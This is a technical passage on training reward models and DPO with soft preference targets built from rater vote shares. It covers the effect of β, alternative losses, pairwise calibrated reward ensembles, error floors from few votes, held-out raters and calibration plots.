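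| β | Best Δ | Factor by which the odds of A rise | Share of A, if the reference writes A and B equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 8.47 | 4,784 | 99.98% |

The last column counts only the times when the policy writes one of the two responses. A target of 0.70 describes raters' preferences, and the policy writes A 70% of the time only in the special case shown in the first row.

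The table's pattern, in which a smaller β moves the policy further, holds only if training runs to completion. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the slope of the loss, which for a soft target is β(q − t) with respect to Δ. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 at a fixed learning rate and measured how far the policy moved by its KL divergence from the reference. The divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at very small values of β the policy hardly moved.

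Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. With a single winner, the slope has an initial size of β/2, so the model learns nothing if β is below 2τ. By the same argument, a target of 0.70 gives an initial slope of only 0.2β, so β must be at least 5τ for training to begin. The values of β in his experiment were far below 0.1, and common optimisers partly compensate for weak slopes, so many developers will never encounter the problem.

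The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so two runs with different β can have nearly the same loss even when one policy has moved several times as far as the other. The loss on held-out votes still tests the predicted probabilities, but it does not measure how far the policy has moved.

### Separate votes, vote shares and sampled votes

A developer with five votes on a pair can train on the vote share, on five separate rows, or on one vote drawn at random in each pass through the data. For a single vote y, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, the slope is q − y. If k of n votes favour A, the slopes for the separate rows average q − k/n, which is also the slope for the vote share. A randomly drawn vote has the same expected slope but adds a variance of (k/n)(1 − k/n), which is zero for a unanimous pair and 0.24 for a 3-to-2 split.

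Separate rows and vote shares are equivalent only if every pair gets the same total weight. Suppose a network must give two pairs the same prediction. One pair has a single vote, for A, and the other has nine votes, six of them for A. Training on the two shares with equal weight gives 0.83, the average of 1 and 0.67. Training on ten separate rows gives 0.70. Separate rows make better use of the votes here, but they also give extra weight to pairs with more raters. In HelpSteer2's original ratings, those were the pairs on which the first three raters differed widely.

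Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether the form of the label matters when the underlying votes are the same. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories. One network was trained on the share of votes for each category, another on a single newly sampled vote in each pass, and a third on the actual votes in rotation. To imitate sparse data, they also drew between 5 and 50 votes per image from the full set. The table gives the log loss against the full distribution of human votes on held-out images.

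| Votes per image | Vote shares | One sampled vote per pass | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With all the votes, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable, and all did far better than majority labels, which had a loss of 0.728. When the researchers shuffled the vote distributions between images, the loss rose to 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten categories.

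With fewer votes, single votes did better than shares at every setting. But each setting had only five training runs, and no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vote shares also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, by almost as much as the methods differed from each other. The expected slope is the same for both methods, so any real advantage must come from the course of training. This may be because a network that sees the same five-vote share 200 times memorises its sampling error, which is harder to do when the label changes. The study did not test shrinking the shares, which addresses the same error.

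A developer should be cautious about sampling one vote per example when training a reward model. Reward models often train for a single pass, in which case sampling would discard four votes out of five. Training on vote shares, or on each vote as a separate row, uses all the votes.

### Soft targets against majority labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft targets with majority labels on three classification tasks. They kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, with ten runs for each label type. The table shows accuracy against the majority label and the KL divergence, which here is the log loss above the minimum set by the raters' disagreement.

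| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft targets | KL, majority labels | KL, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of a text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on soft targets improved predictions of the vote distribution on every task and did not significantly reduce accuracy on any. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the figures in the table give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. They also checked whether the classifier was less certain about items on which people disagreed more. On the sentence task, soft targets raised the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.13 to 0.28, but its uncertainty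 is still only a rough guide to which items divide people.

None of these tasks involved comparing model responses, where the evidence for soft targets is less favourable. Fang and colleagues tested eight combinations of base model and dataset. Ordinary reward models trained on vote shares were more accurate than those trained on majority labels in five combinations and less accurate in three, and their average accuracies were within a point of each other. However, accuracy on single-winner benchmarks is a poor measure of soft targets because it ignores how far apart the two responses' scores are.

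Which type of label performs better can depend on the test. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), models trained on hard labels had the highest F1, a score for matching definite labels, while those trained on vote shares had a lower loss against the vote shares. Developers should therefore choose a test that fits the model's purpose.

### Geometric averaging and margins

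Soft cross-entropy is not the only loss that uses the degree of disagreement. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) changes the DPO loss by replacing the probability of A with a weighted geometric average, π(A)ᵗπ(B)¹⁻ᵗ, and the probability of B with the same average with the weights reversed. The logarithm of their ratio is the original one multiplied by t − (1 − t), so the loss becomes

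−log σ((2t − 1)d).

A target of 0.5 removes the pair from training, and a target of 1 gives the ordinary loss. A target between these values weights the pair, and no finite gap minimizes the loss.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single human label and subtract a margin m from the score gap:

−log σ(d − m), with m = |k − n/2| / (n/2).

Here k is the number of votes for one response among n synthetic votes from a language model. The margin is 1 if the synthetic votes are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards for a pair with a target of 0.70. The synthetic votes for this pair split 7 to 3, so its margin is 0.4.

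| Loss | Push at a gap of 0 | At 0.85 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Margin | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Only soft cross-entropy can reduce the gap. The margin strengthens the push for clear pairs, but an evenly split pair still gets the full push of the ordinary loss. The formula for m takes an absolute value, so the margin doesn't depend on which response the synthetic votes favour. If all ten votes contradict the human label, the margin is 1 and training pushes hardest towards that label.

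Geometric averaging was tested by training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the preference probabilities and later judged the results. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's.

| Task | Ordinary DPO | DPO with soft cross-entropy | DPO with geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
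| Helpful conversation | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless conversation | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

Soft cross-entropy did worst on all four tasks, yet on the planning data it predicted preference labels most accurately of the three. The researchers call this an objective mismatch. A model that reproduces preferences faithfully can still have its most likely answer in a low-reward region, and the usual way of generating text picks that answer.

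This result suggests that β should be retuned when soft cross-entropy is used in DPO. At a given β, soft cross-entropy moves the policy a limited distance, while the other two losses keep moving it further. A smaller β would also move the policy further, so the comparison alone does not show that the geometric form is needed. The evidence also comes from only one AI judge, which supplied the training labels too.

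For a pair with a target of 0.5, soft cross-entropy is lowest when Δ is zero, which means the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. The policy already has those odds at the start of training, so the pair's gradient is zero there. The paper also objects that soft cross-entropy forces the two responses in such a pair to be equally likely, but this is incorrect because the reference model's odds need not be even.

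Padmakumar and colleagues tested their margin on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten others would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with one correct answer, it made almost no difference (0.802 and 0.799). A correlation from 106 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, so the improvement is uncertain. The baseline was an ordinary reward model, so the study does not show whether soft cross-entropy on the same synthetic votes would have done better.

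A developer who wants probabilities should use soft cross-entropy. Geometric averaging suits a developer who cares only about the policy's answers and wants pairs with nearly even preferences to count for less. Ordinal losses for graded votes also give probabilities, but only if their assumption about noise is right.

### What a soft target cannot change

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, and a reward model learns this perfectly. The detailed answer then scores 0.41 higher. A policy that maximises the score always writes the detailed answer, just as it would if the gap were 4. A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap, as Fang and colleagues note, and a smaller gap still leaves the same response ahead.

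Training usually penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, which softens the effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If the reference writes both answers equally often, the policy writes the detailed one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The larger β preserves the split in taste but also preserves mistakes, since a response that loses 90% of votes against an alternative would still appear 10% of the time.

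In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with an ensemble, a small weighted set of reward functions. Each function prefers one response in every pair. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the fraction of raters who prefer A. In the example, a function with weight 0.6 would favour the detailed answer and one with weight 0.4 would favour the brief answer.

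The developer trains a separate policy on each function. The system can then choose a policy at random according to the weights, let the user choose, or show answers from several policies. If it chooses at random, about 40% of requests get the brief answer. Each policy can still maximise its own reward and avoid answers that nearly everyone rejects.

Such ensembles can be small. If we draw k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the ensemble's share for a pair is the vote share among those k raters. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of five functions therefore has an average squared error of 0.05 or less, and 25 functions are enough for 0.01.

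The proof does not say how to find the ensemble, because nobody observes the raters' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. They therefore build the ensemble step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction from each share.
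3. Train the next reward model on what is left.
4. Refit all the weights, then return to the second step.

They trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models usually had a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward could reach, and the gains levelled off at about six.

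That benchmark is easy to beat if the aim is to predict votes. A deterministic reward predicts 0 or 1 for every pair, so its squared error at p = 0.6 is at least 0.16. An ordinary reward model trained on soft targets could predict 0.6 and have no error. The comparison is fair only for policies that depend on the order of the scores but not on the size of the gaps between them, which is the case Halpern and colleagues have in mind.

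An ensemble might also contain reward functions that reflect almost nobody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the weight of such outliers, but it is very loose when the data is divided. With a calibration error of 0.01 and HelpSteer2's average majority of 74%, the limit would allow functions that disagree with 90% of votes to hold most of the weight. A developer should therefore inspect each function's choices before training a policy on the ensemble.

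Each function ranks the responses, so the ensemble is a mixture of rankings. Pairwise votes seldom determine such a mixture, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching how often raters pick each response as the best of three would require data on rankings or choices among more than two responses.

### The error floor set by few votes

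To test predictions, a developer compares them with the votes of raters whom the model has not seen. The comparison has a minimum error that no model can avoid. Let p be the true probability of preferring A, q the prediction and v the vote share among m held-out raters. Write the error q − v as (q − p) + (p − v), square it, and average over possible groups of raters. The cross term disappears because v averages to p, leaving

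average (q − v)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

The last term is the floor. With p = 0.6 and five raters, it is 0.24/5 = 0.048, which is the error of a perfect prediction. A prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.058, and a prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.138. Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for their ensembles and show that minimising the observed error is still sound, because the floor is the same for every model.

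The developer can estimate the floor from the votes and subtract it. The quantity v(1 − v)/(m − 1) averages to p(1 − p)/m, so its mean over all held-out pairs estimates the mean floor. This requires at least two held-out votes per pair.

Errors from datasets with different numbers of votes are not comparable without this correction. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict the distribution of preferences, reports a mean squared error of 0.076 for the best version of one model. At p = 0.6, the floor is 0.08 with three votes per pair and about 0.005 with fifty, so an error of that size would be excellent with three votes and poor with fifty.

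Log loss also has a floor, which is 0.673 at p = 0.6 however many raters vote, so a loss of 0.68 on evenly matched pairs doesn't indicate a bad model. Both measures are lowest on average at the true probability. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalise a confident mistake, and log loss has no upper limit on that penalty. *Judging with Confidence* found that rewarding its judges by squared error worked better than rewarding them by log loss, and suggests that the heavy penalties made training unstable.

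### Holding out raters as well as prompts

Held-out prompts show whether the reward model can predict preferences about new text. But if the same raters judged both the training and test prompts, their shared tastes can make the model look better than it is.

The developer should divide both the prompts and the raters, train on one part of each, and test on held-out raters' votes on held-out prompts. With MultiPref, this could mean setting aside 38 of the 189 raters. Held-out raters from the same recruitment service may still differ from the model's eventual users, so the test cannot detect a bias that the whole pool shares. One rater's votes also tend to be correlated, so the developer should compute error bars by resampling whole raters. Treating every vote as independent would make the results look too precise.

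Targets can also be tested on their own, before any reward model exists. The analyst fits them to some raters' votes and uses them to predict other raters' votes on the same pairs. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three votes are available for fitting, and one vote is held out. The expected squared errors are:

| Target | Squared error on the held-out vote |
|---|---|
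| Majority label | 0.300 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.250 |
| Vote share | 0.222 |
| Vote share with one imaginary vote for each response | 0.200 |
| True probability | 0.167 |

The majority label does worse than predicting 0.5 for everything. Simple shrinkage removes two-fifths of the vote share's avoidable error, which brings the error to 0.200. A latent-utility model needs to beat that figure in this situation, and it cannot get below 0.167. If the dataset has several responses per prompt, a plain Bradley-Terry fit is the next baseline to beat. If a model with variances or covariances predicts no better than Bradley-Terry, its extra parameters are not justified.

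Small improvements take many votes to detect. In the earlier worked example, the fitted target for A over B was 0.64 and the raw share was 0.70. If 0.64 were correct, its squared error would average 0.0036 less per pair than the raw share's. With five held-out votes per pair, the developer would need about 200 such pairs for that difference to be twice its standard error.

### Plotting calibration

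A calibration plot shows the ranges in which a model's predicted probabilities are too high or too low, which an average error can't show. The developer groups pairs by predicted probability, for example from 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each group's average held-out vote share against its average prediction. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. A group with 200 independent votes and a share of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small departures from the diagonal are weak evidence of miscalibration.

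The developer must decide which response counts as A without looking at the test votes. Suppose every pair has a true probability of 0.6 and five held-out votes. If the developer always labels the majority's choice as A, the plotted share of votes for A averages 0.70, and a model that correctly predicts 0.6 looks underconfident. The developer can avoid this by choosing A at random or by making A the response that the model scores higher.

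A model can be well calibrated overall and still be equally confident about pairs where annotators agree and pairs where they disagree, as Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary reward models, so it helps to report results separately by level of disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares model scores with human scores on 500 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.43 on all pairs and 0.25 on the 300 with the most disagreement. Part of such a drop can be statistical, because average human scores probably vary less among pairs with more disagreement, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors are no larger.

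Models that predict a distribution of utilities also need several ratings of the same response. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares its model's predictions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often for responses that raters disagreed about more.

### Symptoms and likely causes

Some failures show up only when the developer looks at raters one at a time. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling people who use a rating scale differently produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual one. It corrects this by estimating an adjustment for each rater and shrinking the adjustments of all raters towards a common value. Other failures begin in the loss, the votes or the policy:

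| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are more extreme than held-out shares | Majority labels, unshrunk shares, or a loss with no finite best gap | Shrink the targets or use soft cross-entropy |
| Predictions are too close to 0.5 | Too strong a prior, or many careless votes in the training data | Weaken the prior and check the raters' attention |
| Held-out loss rises while training loss falls | The network is memorising individual votes | Stop earlier or shrink the targets |
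| Divided and agreed pairs get the same confidence | The network has not learned which texts divide people | Collect more pairs with several votes |
| Predictions are good for familiar raters and poor for new ones | Too few raters, or raters with similar tastes | Recruit more widely and model the raters' tastes |
| Targets are good for compared pairs and poor for others | Utilities do not fit one scale, or the votes do not identify the variances | Add linking comparisons or remove parameters |
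| Predictions are right on average but wrong in each display order | An order effect | Add a term for position |
| The policy hardly changes | Targets near 0.5, or β too small for the learning rate | Check the slopes and raise the learning rate |
| The reward is calibrated, but the policy serves only the majority | The policy maximises one score | Use an ensemble or personalised rewards |

If the model ranks responses well but its probabilities are uniformly too extreme or too cautious, the developer may not need to retrain it. Multiplying every score gap by one constant, chosen to minimise the log loss on a separate set of votes, can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking. This rescaling cannot help when the model is overconfident about some pairs and underconfident about others with the same score gap.
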